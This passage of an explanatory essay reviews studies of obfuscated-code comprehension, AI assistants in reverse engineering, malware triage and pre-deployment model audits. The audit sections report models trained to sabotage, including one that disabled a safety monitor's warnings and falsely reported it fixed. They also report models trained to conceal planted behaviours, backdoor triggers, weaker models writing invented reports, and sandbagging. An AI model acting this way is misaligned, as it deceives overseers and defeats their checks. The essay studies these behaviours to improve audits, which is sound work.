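Across both languages, uninformative names lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, while altered control flow lowered it by about 6. This is probably because predicting an output means following every step, so names help less and a tangled order does more harm than in a 1,200-line program, where most of the work is finding the few lines that matter.

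Oddly, every obfuscated version of the Python code did better than the original. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original names encouraged hasty guesses. But each percentage is based on only about 60 answers, so the improvement could be due to chance.

With misleading names, correct answers tended to take longer than wrong ones in both languages, while with most of the other versions correct answers tended to be faster. Some students seem to have trusted the misleading names and answered quickly, while others checked them against the code. The people who misread `replaceChars` also made the mistake of trusting names, although nobody had chosen those names to mislead them.

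### Does programming experience help?

If experts read quickly because they recognise names and familiar structures, obfuscation should hinder them more than it hinders beginners. In *The Effectiveness of Source Code Obfuscation*, an earlier report on the two renaming experiments, Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues concluded that renaming narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students. The evidence was thin, because no test of this effect reached statistical significance.

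The conclusion also depends on how one measures the gap. On clear code, the PhD students gave 0.15 correct answers per minute and the master's students 0.08. On renamed code, the figures were 0.06 and 0.02. The difference shrank from 0.07 to 0.04, but the PhD students went from about twice as fast as the master's students to about three times as fast.

Hänsch, Schankin and colleagues (2018) provide better evidence in *Programming Experience Might Not Help in Comprehending Obfuscated Source Code Efficiently*. They partly repeated the experiments with 66 students and again found that experienced programmers did better overall, but that obfuscation narrowed their lead considerably. However, Zhang, De Sutter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empirical Studies on Adversarial Reverse Engineering with Students* that the study assigned students to four groups at random without balancing their skills.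 With so few students in each group, some of the differences between groups may come from differences in skill.

The participants were students with varying programming experience, so the result is weak evidence about specialists in obfuscated code. But the wrong kind of practice may not help much. In the five experiments on renaming and branches, students answered questions more efficiently in their second session, but mainly when the code was clear.

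Hänsch and colleagues also found that some obfuscation slows people down considerably even when they have a tool that can undo it. This supports an old distinction between potent obfuscation, which is hard for people to read, and resilient obfuscation, which is hard for software to remove. A method can be potent without being resilient if people don't use the tool or don't know how to use it.

### What readers do when a cue disappears

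The students could cope with obfuscated code by using another cue, running the program, or undoing the obfuscation before reading on.

Without meaningful names, the master's students ran the program more often, typically 4 to 10 times instead of 2 to 4. The master's students found the debugger difficult, while the PhD students used it more on renamed code than on clear code. The PhD students also used the editor's renaming command more, which lets a reader replace a meaningless name everywhere after working out what it stands for. Less experienced students tended to leave the code as it was.

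Running the program also shows which branches it takes, which helps a reader find code that might be safe to delete. But a branch that doesn't run in ten tests may still run in the eleventh, so the reader needs a proof that it never runs. In the racing example, the proof that *v*(*v* − 1) is even justifies deleting the last line. This matters most in malware, where the rare branch may be the one the analyst is looking for.

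Professionals make similar choices but have more options. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, 2017) analyses three reports by penetration testers, who are paid to attack software so that its owner can improve it. Besides understanding the code and building an attack, the testers spent effort choosing and adapting tools and defeating or bypassing the protections.

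According to Zhang and colleagues, some of whom helped to run the study, the professionals had a month to attack programs of up to 338,000 lines. They often guessed which protections a program used and chose the easiest way past them. If they recognised a protection from earlier work, they could reuse an attack that had worked then.

Reverse engineers can also rely on knowing what the software is for. Someone who cheats at games, for example, knows that the amount of gold shown on the screen must be somewhere in memory. The player can earn or spend some gold and look for a stored number that changes to match. Renaming every variable in the program doesn't prevent this.

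We know little about how often professionals choose each approach or which works best. The companies that took part banned screen recordings and questionnaires, and they could veto the publication of details. When researchers later offered $10,000 in prizes to reverse engineers who would install recording software, one person objected on Reddit that this meant selling techniques to a protection company.

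Zhang and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of reverse engineers and found no other experiment in which professionals attacked protected native software for long enough to use their full skills. Most experiments lasted a few hours and used tiny programs. In seven of the nine student experiments with obfuscated programs, the participants received source code, and the obfuscation was usually a single simple method. Commercial products combine several methods, which can greatly enlarge a program. In *Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs*, Regano, Canavese and colleagues (2025) combined two forms of flattening on a small arithmetic quiz program for students, and it grew from 219 lines to 1,024.

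The student experiments are therefore most useful for showing which cues people depend on for a given task. A company can't use them to predict how many days a protection will last. Even the relative delays may not carry over to professionals, who might remove in minutes an obfuscation that delays a student by an hour, or might face one that breaks their tools.

### Accidental and deliberate difficulty in networks

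None of these experiments involved neural networks, so their lessons for auditors are inferences. They depend on why a network is hard to read.

Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, is a by-product of learning. It helps the network do its task, and nobody chose it to mislead an auditor. In this respect it is more like ordinary compilation, which discards names because the processor doesn't need them, than like obfuscation.

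The most useful lesson for superposition is to undo the transformation before reading, as the PhD students did when they restored names. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are meant to do this, with the errors described earlier. Because nobody designed these errors to mislead, an auditor can learn about them by testing the tool on features whose meaning is already known, and the results should be a reasonable guide to how it performs on similar features elsewhere. But accidental errors can still hide something important, such as a weak feature that disappears from the readings when a stronger one is active.

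Training can also produce a model that conceals a behaviour or denies it when asked, whether or not anyone intended this. Such concealment is closer to obfuscation, because it can affect the evidence an auditor would normally check.

When one cue is unreliable, an auditor can switch to others, as the students did when names were missing. If a model's answers deny a behaviour, the auditor can examine its responses to varied prompts, its activations, or its differences from an earlier version. These sources can fail too, but one form of concealment is less likely to affect them all. Tests on ordinary models are a poor guide to how well a method copes with concealment, just as a decompiler's performance on ordinary programs is a poor guide to its performance on obfuscated ones.

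A model's denial that it has a behaviour is also weaker evidence if the model might be concealing it. As an invented example, suppose that models without the behaviour deny having it 99% of the time, and that models with the behaviour but no concealment deny it 40% of the time. A denial then multiplies the odds that the behaviour is present by 0.40 / 0.99, or about 0.4. If models that conceal the behaviour deny it 95% of the time, the factor is about 0.96, and the denial is almost worthless as evidence. An auditor who can't rule out concealment should use a factor closer to 0.96.

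Relying on test runs to judge which of a model's features matter carries the same risk as deleting program branches that never ran. A feature that stays inactive in every test may be irrelevant, or the tests may have lacked the input that activates it, such as the year that led Hubinger and colleagues' model to write vulnerable code.

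## Asking an AI assistant to explain a part

A reverse engineer who can't make sense of a function can now ask a language model what it does. Decompiler plugins let the engineer right-click the function and get a summary, new names for the variables, or a list of possible vulnerabilities. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help lets people understand a program better or faster.

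The study began with a survey of 153 practitioners. About a third sometimes used language models in reverse engineering, and another third did so often or always. Two thirds called the models occasionally beneficial, a quarter highly advantageous, and 7% unhelpful. The most common use was summarising functions. All respondents had already tried the models, so the survey excludes people who avoid them.

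### Two binaries, one with an assistant

For the experiment, Basque and colleagues recruited 48 of the survey's respondents. Half called themselves experts and had six years of experience on average, and half called themselves novices and had two. Everyone worked on two small binaries with 26 functions each. One, RPC, was a server that lets only its administrator load files. The other, Secrets, was a file manager that encrypts its users' files with weak keys. Participants had to explain in writing how an outsider could read a protected file.

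Participants used IDA Pro and could not run the programs. The researchers gave each person an AI assistant for one of the two binaries, chosen at random. Participants could pick from several GPT-4o-generation models. They sent the assistant 1,517 queries in 109 hours of work.

Two researchers marked each explanation from 0 to 8, with seven points for specific discoveries and one for a complete solution. The main measure combined this score with speed:

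understanding rate = score / minutes worked

Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute on their own and 0.07 with the assistant. Basque and colleagues report an increase of about 98% (*p* = 0.03), which is consistent with these rounded rates. Experts' small gain was not significant. Novices with the assistant did not differ significantly from experts, but with 24 people in each group, this doesn't prove that they were equally good. We also can't tell from the rate whether novices understood more or only worked faster, since two points in 50 minutes and four points in 100 minutes both give 0.04.

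Elsewhere, the paper gives the novices' unassisted rate as 0.06, which would reduce the gain to about 17%. The 0.06 is probably an average over both sessions, because 0.04 and 0.07 average 0.055 and the scores printed beside the 0.06 match the averages for all sessions.

*ALT4Decompile* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a decompiler based on a language model, with the least experienced users benefiting most. But its 12 participants only voted for the output they found most helpful, and such votes may not reflect actual benefit. In the larger study, many experts praised assistant features that had not measurably helped them.

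### Standard algorithms and custom code

The experts spent their time differently with the assistant, which their averages don't show. They were much quicker on four functions that contained standard algorithms, such as Base64 decoding and heapsort. The paper gives the speedup as at least 248%, which is unclear because nobody can cut a time by more than 100%. The abstract gives it as up to 2.4 times faster, so the percentage is best read as a ratio. At that rate, a function that took ten minutes without the assistant would take about four with it.

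On two functions with custom logic, experts took at least three times as long with the assistant as without it. They also returned to the one that handled server requests up to 14 more times. Basque and colleagues suggest that experts spent the time they saved on the harder parts of the program. The assistant's explanations of the custom code may also have confused them, and the timings can't distinguish between these possibilities.

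The assistants were good at naming standard algorithms too. For 13 functions of this kind, they chose a suitable name 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. The paper calls this difference significant but prints *p* = 0.4, which would mean it could easily be due to chance. The number may be a misprint for 0.04. People did slightly better on 37 other functions, with 65% compared with 57%, but that difference was not significant.

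### Names that readers write themselves

With the assistant, the number of names, types and comments in participants' copies of the program rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. Participants who added more of these by hand tended to get higher scores (*p* = 0.01), but the number the assistant added was not significantly related to scores (*p* = 0.34).

One function in Secrets shows how a correct name can leave out what the reader needs. In a decompiler it might look roughly like this:

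```c
unsigned sub_401a20(char *a1, int a2) {
    unsigned v1 = 5381;
    for (int i = 0; i < a2; i++)
        v1 = v1 * 33 + a1[i];
    return v1;
}
```

The numbers 5381 and 33 identify DJB2, a published hash function, so an assistant would probably suggest the name `djb2_hash`. But to break into the file manager, the reader has to notice that the program stores the hash of each user's key in a file that other users can read. An attacker can then try keys until one produces the stored hash. Someone who names the function `hash_of_user_key` must have looked at the code that calls it.

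Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name helps people understand code because it makes them commit to a guess about what the code is for. Participants had higher understanding rates if they often asked for a summary of a function and then renamed it themselves, a sequence that occurred 154 times. But people can also name a function well because they already understand it. The researchers didn't tell anyone to write names, so they can't say how much each effect contributes to the relationship.

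### Asking once or asking repeatedly

Basque and colleagues compared the ten participants who had the highest understanding rates on their assisted binary with the ten who had the lowest. The two groups sent a similar number of queries overall, 29 and 37 on average, but the top group sent half as many for each function they asked about (1.7, compared with 3.4). Eleven of the 48 participants usually asked all their questions about a function the first time they opened it, and nine of them were in the top ten.

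An early summary may well help, because the reader can check it against the code while reading. But people who are still lost after one answer keep asking, so repeated questions could be a sign of confusion rather than a cause of it. The groups also differed in skill, since the top ten included five experts and the bottom ten only one.

The same doubt applies to the conclusion that assistants do worse on long functions. The evidence is that the top group sent about half as many queries about such functions as the bottom group, which doesn't measure how good the answers were. The study randomized only who had the assistant on which binary, so the novices' gain is good evidence that the assistant helped them, but the findings about how to use it are correlations.

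### A flaw that did not exist

Three participants wrongly reported that the RPC server had a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory. The assistant had suggested an overflow to each of them, in three different functions, and they spent at least twice as long as average on those functions.

Mistakes were common without the assistant too. Of the 96 explanations, 20 described something wrong or nonexistent, and half of these came from sessions without the assistant. A summary from EURECOM, the French institute where one of the researchers works, attributes false leads in about 20% of sessions to the assistant. The paper links only the three invented overflows to the assistant's suggestions.

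Participants who more often used the command for finding vulnerabilities tended to score lower. This could be because its answers were misleading, or because people tried it when they were stuck. They used it only 34 times in total, compared with 625 requests for summaries.

### What newer models do with the same binaries

Models have improved a great deal since then. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave the same two binaries to nine newer models, which worked alone in IDA Pro. They scored the results out of seven, leaving out the extra point for a complete solution:

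| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 needed about 11 minutes per binary. The best humans needed 75 minutes for RPC and 47 for Secrets. The source code of both programs was public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen it. The scoring criteria and sample solutions were never published.

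The strong models worked very differently from people. About 86% of the function views by people in RPC were returns to functions they had already seen, compared with 8% for the strong models. These models also never renamed anything or wrote a comment, although they had commands for both. They probably didn't need to, because the code they had read stayed in their context, the text a model can draw on while it works. This only works if the program fits in the context. Doria and colleagues estimate that even a context of a million word fragments is too small for the decompiled code of 39% of popular Windows applications.

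Some of the weaker models wrote reports based on almost no evidence. Of 17 runs that scored zero, 12 made at most two useful calls to the decompiler before writing a complete and largely invented explanation. A reader could not have told from the fluent text how little work had gone into it.

Results were less impressive in a broader test, *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models 88 reverse-engineering puzzles from security competitions. Claude Opus 4.7 did best and solved 62%. On the harder of the two sets of puzzles, models recognised the central algorithm in 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed ones. More money, more rounds or an instruction not to give up turned at most 15% of the failures into successes, so most failures probably came from a lack of understanding. Each model had one attempt per puzzle and a budget of about $3, and stronger models have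 appeared since.

Both tests measured models working alone, so they don't show how well a person works with one. The experts in the first study may have gained little because the assistant had less expertise than they did, in which case a stronger one should help them more. Research on software developers hasn't settled this either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that experienced developers took 20% longer when they used AI tools from early 2025. It tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools (METR, 2026), but many developers declined because they didn't want to work without AI. METR therefore considers the new results unreliable, and thinks they probably understate how much the tools help.

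In *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 48 papers published up to July 2026 and still list invented content among the main problems. Kohli and colleagues warn that a model can turn a binary into clean, readable source code that behaves slightly differently from the original.

### Understanding code that an assistant wrote

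An assistant that makes no mistakes could still leave its user with a weaker grasp of the code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested this on 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java alone and another with a language model's help. For a third piece, they read only a description of what the code should do. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They then planted errors in all three pieces and, without warning, asked the participants to find them.

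| Code | Errors found | Average search time |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the model | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The difference between the first two rows is unlikely to come from bad code, because the researchers tested every solution and sent it back if it failed. But participants spent about ten minutes longer on the task when they worked alone. That extra time with the code, rather than having written it themselves, may explain why they knew it better. The result is also only just significant (*p* = 0.043 for the time per error found). And many people would accept half a minute of extra searching and a slightly higher risk of missing an error to save ten minutes of writing.

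Participants often didn't notice a difference. Before searching for errors, 18 of 33 rated their understanding of the two pieces of code equally. According to the abstract, those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

Experiments on learning also suggest that how people use an assistant matters, though their results differ on its overall effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who learned to use a new programming library with AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In the other, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without it, by a modest 0.27 standard deviations. People who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write their text lost their gains when they no longer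 had it.

In both experiments, participants chose how to use the assistant, so more motivated learners may have asked for more explanations. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has the same weakness. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. Those who asked may have been worse at the puzzles to begin with.

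### When the part belongs to a network

Language models already label features, summarise attribution graphs and run whole investigations of other models. None of the experiments above studied people who read networks with such help, so applying the findings to auditors is an inference. Whether it holds depends on which findings came from the weakness of the assistants and which from the way people learn.

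| Finding | Would a stronger assistant change it? |
|---|---|
| Experts gained little | Probably, if it knows more than they do |
| Three people reported an invented flaw | Such errors should become rarer, but people may also check less |
| Slower participants asked more often | Unclear, because confusion may cause the questions |
| Only people's own names went with higher scores | Probably not, if writing names helps people think |
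| People knew code less well if a model helped write it | Probably not, because the code had passed its tests |

There is a good case for letting the assistant do most of the reading. The strongest models did as well as the best of 48 people on two binaries, in a fraction of the time. An auditor with a deadline needs a correct answer and may never have to look at the same part of the network again, so it matters little whether the auditor could explain the part from memory a week later. Advice based on GPT-4o could also make auditors waste time on work that a newer model does better.

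The argument against asking an assistant is that someone still has to decide whether its answer is right. This is easy in the competition puzzles, where the secret text a model finds is either correct or not. A reverse engineer can usually test a reported buffer overflow by sending the program a very long input. An explanation of a neural network is harder to check, because a plausible story about a few features can fit most of the evidence and still be wrong.

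Assistants may also lose their main advantage on networks. With programs, they were most useful for standard algorithms, where a reader who has the correct name knows exactly what the code computes. A trained network contains few parts that are standard in this sense, and even an induction head that the assistant recognises correctly may not have its usual function.

An auditor can therefore safely delegate more when they can check the conclusion without understanding the part. Suppose the assistant reports that one feature makes the model flatter its users. The auditor can suppress the feature on new prompts and see whether the flattery stops, without knowing much about how the assistant identified the feature. But if the assistant reports that it found nothing worrying, no single experiment can confirm this. The auditor has to know which parts the assistant examined and how, especially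 since some models wrote full reports on binaries they had barely opened.

An experiment could test whether writing their own notes helps auditors. Every auditor would get the same summaries from an assistant. A randomly chosen half would write their own label for each feature before moving on, and the other half would get the assistant's labels. The organisers would then compare how many planted behaviours each group found in the same time.

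Whether or not writing a note affects memory, it can make an explanation easier to test. Suppose the assistant summarises an attribution graph as "The model recognises that the user is a doctor and gives a more technical answer." The auditor could accept this summary, or take a minute to write, "Feature 4127 responds to the title 'Dr'. If it causes the technical language, changing 'Dr Lee' to 'Mr Lee' should make the answer simpler, and so should suppressing the feature." The note contains two tests that the summary lacks. If the answer stays just as technical in both, the auditor should reject the explanation, even if the assistant is usually right.

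## Working to a deadline: malware triage and model audits

*Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports that a typical antivirus company collects more than 350,000 suspicious programs a day. Software deals with most of them, and human analysts choose some of the rest to study. This sorting is called triage. Someone who has to report on an AI model before its release faces a similar choice, because automated tools can produce far more conversations with the model than anyone has time to read.

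### What malware analysts skip

*An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 21 analysts from 18 companies. The analysts typically examined 5 to 20 samples a week and saved most of their effort for malware that looked new. Automated systems compare a sample's text and network addresses with those of known malware, then run the sample and check its actions against earlier records. If it matches a known family, it moves down the queue. Ten of the analysts also put the newest samples first, because attackers often use a piece of malware for only a few hours or days.

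This saves time only if the match is right, and 14 analysts said that recognising variants was still difficult. A new kind of attack that resembles an old one may get very little attention.

Fifteen of the analysts usually run a sample for less than five minutes, because they have a limited number of machines and a short run gives the malware less time to do damage. Malware that waits before acting may do nothing suspicious in that time. Some analysts speed up the test machine's clock to get past the wait, but malware can detect this. Four therefore prefer to let samples run for hours.

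Many analysts read code only when quicker methods fail. One analyst first runs a malware sample on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. If the sample does nothing, he tries a physical computer, in case the malware has detected the simulation. If it still does nothing, he reads its code in a disassembler. Analysts who have to report everything a sample can do rely more on reading its code, since a sample may have abilities it doesn't use in a test.

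Under a deadline, analysts probably first skip detailed reading of the code and close study of anything that looks familiar. This is a guess based on what they put off on an ordinary day, because Yong Wong and colleagues asked about normal routines and didn't observe anyone as a deadline approached.

Experts seem to check more thoroughly than novices before declaring a file safe. Aonzo and colleagues built a game in which 72 novices and 38 experts had an hour to judge whether each of 20 programs was malicious. The report on each program started blank. Players could reveal up to 15 kinds of information, such as the program's network traffic or the text inside it, but they lost a point for nearly everything they revealed. On harmless programs, the experts revealed many more kinds of information than the novices, despite the penalty, and made fewer mistakes. One clear sign of malicious behaviour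 can be enough to condemn a program, but an analyst has to rule out all the likely signs before clearing it.

Everyone in the game had the same hour, so the game doesn't show how a time limit changes people's judgement. The average of three minutes per program was also generous. In an earlier study that Aonzo and colleagues cite, professionals often classified a sample in under 30 seconds.

### What time pressure does to a review

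Experiments that compare hurried and unhurried people reading code are hard to find. The nearest equivalents come from software testing and from the review of requirements, the documents that set out what a program should do. Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014), in *Time Pressure*, asked 54 students to look for defects in the requirements for a cash machine and an online shop, such as a missing rule about what happens when the machine runs out of money. The students also had to write test cases. To create time pressure, the researchers multiplied a student's points by a number that fell with every minute between 5 and 85:

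multiplier = 1.9 − 0.02 × minutes

Finishing in 30 minutes multiplied a student's points by 1.3, and taking an hour multiplied them by 0.7. Most students did one task with this incentive and the other without it.

| Average result | With time pressure | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | 4.32 |
| Test case score | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Test case score per hour | 32.5 | 22.7 |

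The number of defects found per hour differed significantly, but the total number did not. Students who spent longer tended to find more defects (a correlation of 0.43). Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that people under time pressure find fewer defects only because they have less time, not because they become worse at finding them.

In an experiment with 130 participants, *More testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2013) found that testers under time pressure detected 71% more defects per hour but fewer in total. However, the hurried and unhurried groups worked in different settings. The review *What do we know about time pressure in software development?* (2021) concludes that most of the evidence points to higher productivity and lower quality.

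Defects per hour is a sensible measure if all defects matter about equally and somebody else will catch the rest, but a poor one for an audit that depends on finding one rare behaviour. The students also had a clear, simple task, whereas an auditor often doesn't know what kind of problem to look for. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend time pressure only for tasks like the students', in moderation and for short periods.

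People may not notice how hurrying affects their work. *Effect of time-pressure on perceived and actual performance in functional software testing* reports experiments with 87 graduate students in which time pressure affected how well they tested software but had no significant effect on how well they thought they had done.

### Five models in two hours

Anthropic has tested whether its own audits work under a time limit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic. They instructed a model to carry out sabotage, collected its responses, removed the instructions and the model's private planning, and trained the new models on what was left. They then added two models without this training and ran an auditing game, in which the auditor has to work out which models have the planted behaviour.

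Most of the auditing was automated. An AI agent called Petri turned about 700 short instructions into about 2,100 long test conversations, then scored and summarised them. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models and got all five right.

| Model | Extra training | Stood out in Petri's overall results? | Bowman's estimate that it was a saboteur |
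|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | No | Under 50% |
| Second harmless model | Documents about Claude's principles | No | Under 50% |
| Subtle saboteur | Coding and question answering | No | Over 97% |
| Subtle saboteur with a motive | Coding, and documents explaining why it sabotages Anthropic | No | Over 97% |
| Flagrant saboteur | Coding | Yes | Over 97% |

Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only the flagrant saboteur, but its transcripts contained clear evidence against all three models. Petri had also nearly always scored and summarised each transcript correctly. In one transcript, a user asked the flagrant saboteur to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model changed the functions that load the monitor's warning signs so that they returned empty lists, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

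Averaging can hide such evidence. Suppose Petri scores 400 transcripts from each model on a scale of 1 to 10, and a harmless but erratic model averages 3. A saboteur behaves the same way except in four transcripts, where it scores 10 instead of 3. This raises its average by 4 × 7 / 400 = 0.07. If individual scores typically vary by 2 points, chance moves the average by about 2 / √400 = 0.1, so nobody could detect the difference from the averages. But somebody who sorts the transcripts by score will find those four near the top.

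Bowman did roughly this, and found most of the evidence by reading transcripts that scored high on measures such as sabotage or bizarre behaviour. He still needed judgement, because the harmless models also behaved worryingly at times. One gave a false report while acting as a monitor, but he found no further clear cases of sabotage by that model. An analyst interviewed by Yong Wong and colleagues likewise said that malware reports are easy to misread without knowing how ordinary software behaves. The harmless models in this game were unusually erratic. If they had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models, the average scores would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs.

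The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit, and they sometimes sabotaged coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave Petri more chances to catch them. The test was also a single game with one very experienced auditor. Bowman relied on what the models wrote and did, including their written reasoning, so the game doesn't show how useful the models' weights or activations would have been.

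### AuditBench and its thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a much larger scale in *AuditBench*, using AI agents as the auditors. They made copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations that demonstrated it, and in others with invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to reveal it when asked. In the weaker version of this training, the models learned from answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger version, called KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confessions gave 56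 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could write about 25,000 word fragments per investigation and then had to make ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. This standard is lenient, because someone given the ten guesses would still have to work out which one was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

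| Tools besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues a raw text instead of answering a user | 34.5–35.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling: the agent writes the start of the model's answer | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with many automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with many automatically written prompts | 53.2% |
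| Prefilling with many automatically written prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In an earlier summary, published in March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues give slightly different figures of about 37% for chat alone and over 50% for the best tools. In both versions, the most successful tools are black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. A second language model writes varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

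Most of this gain came from models trained on documents. On these, text completion with automatic prompts succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training against confessions and 82.6% after the stronger. The overall figure of 58.0% therefore implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on example conversations. A model that learned its behaviour from documents may reproduce parts of them when asked to continue a text, so the tool's success could depend on how the researchers trained these models. A commercial model with a bad habit may have learned it in a different way.

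White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, had mixed results. On models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confessions, the five white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On models trained on conversations with the same weaker training, they made almost no difference. After the stronger training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

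A white-box tool could still be very useful for a particular behaviour. Some of the models argued against regulating AI whenever a user mentioned specific legislation. In one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features included several about regulation. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. But prefilling with automatic prompts succeeded in 15 runs without access to the activations.

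No white-box tool helped with the models that flattered Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting, because it had no reason to say it worked at Anthropic. When it tried user sampling with automatic prompts, the models wrote messages from users who said they worked there. The agent then sent similar messages, compared the answers with those given to other users, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two models with the weaker training.

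The models hardest to audit were trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confessions. On these models, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and the best did only 2.1 percentage points better.

### Why useful evidence didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour, without asking an agent to investigate. Some tools that did well on this test gave the agent little or no help. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations for it.

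The agent underused good tools. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. The automatic prompts helped largely because they did the exploring for the agent.

Tools also distracted the agent from better lines of inquiry. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of these runs, it asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise. The summaries helped it find models that gave in to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but its success with a behaviour related to animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37. Steering a model towards honesty did more harm, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

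The agent sometimes saw the right evidence but failed to work out what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found an active feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, but it needed to set an impossible task and look at the model's code. In another case, Petri's summaries described the planted behaviour, a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent decided that the model was flattering the user.

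People in the earlier studies made similar mistakes. One of Votipka's engineers avoided running a program because switching tools seemed daunting. In Basque's experiment, three people spent far longer than average on functions in which an assistant had reported flaws that didn't exist. Alex had plotted the repeating layers of Jane Street's network days before he realised that they pointed to a hash function.

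These cases show that people can fail in the same ways as the agent, but not that they fail as often. A person might try an unfamiliar tool out of curiosity, or lose patience with a long list of features sooner than an agent would. AuditBench is therefore good evidence of which tools helped one small model within a fixed budget, but only weak evidence of which would help a human auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may also need less help choosing prompts.

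### Why interpretability tools did better in 2025

AuditBench seems to contradict an earlier result. In July 2025, Anthropic presented an investigator agent that could chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The researchers tested it on a game in which the auditor has to discover a model's hidden goal. Three of four human teams had previously succeeded at this game. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and both the interpretability tools and the training data search were key to those successes.

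The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses. To reduce this problem, the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. This approach is attractive under a deadline, since ten copies need little more time than one. If ten copies worked independently and each had a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one would find the goal would be 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%, but somebody would still have to recognise the right answer among ten reports.

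No experiment has isolated why the 2025 result and AuditBench differ, but how the models were trained probably explains part of it. The 2025 game inspired AuditBench's method of training on documents, and white-box tools helped on average only on models trained this way. Experiments on model diffing also found that narrow training on invented documents leaves unusually clear traces in a model's activations. The 2025 game may therefore most resemble the easiest of AuditBench's four groups.

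AuditBench also differed in comparing the interpretability tools with tools that ran many varied prompts. If an agent can otherwise only chat, a sparse autoencoder may be its best source of new ideas, but that advantage shrinks when other software supplies plenty of ideas from the model's own outputs. None of AuditBench's tools searched the training data, so it did not test the other half of the 2025 result.

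Anthropic also warned that it had developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the result may be unrepresentative. AuditBench is the better guide to how tools perform across a range of models. But an auditor with a new model doesn't know which of the four groups it resembles, if any, and Sheshadri and colleagues say the same about future commercial models.

### Models that hold back or suspect a test

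Reading the most suspicious transcripts works when a model occasionally does something flagrant. It is much less useful against sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. Each poor answer may look like an honest mistake, so an auditor would need to examine the model's average performance over many tasks, even though averages concealed the rare acts of sabotage in the game with five models. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't seen their automated auditors do this kind of investigation well.

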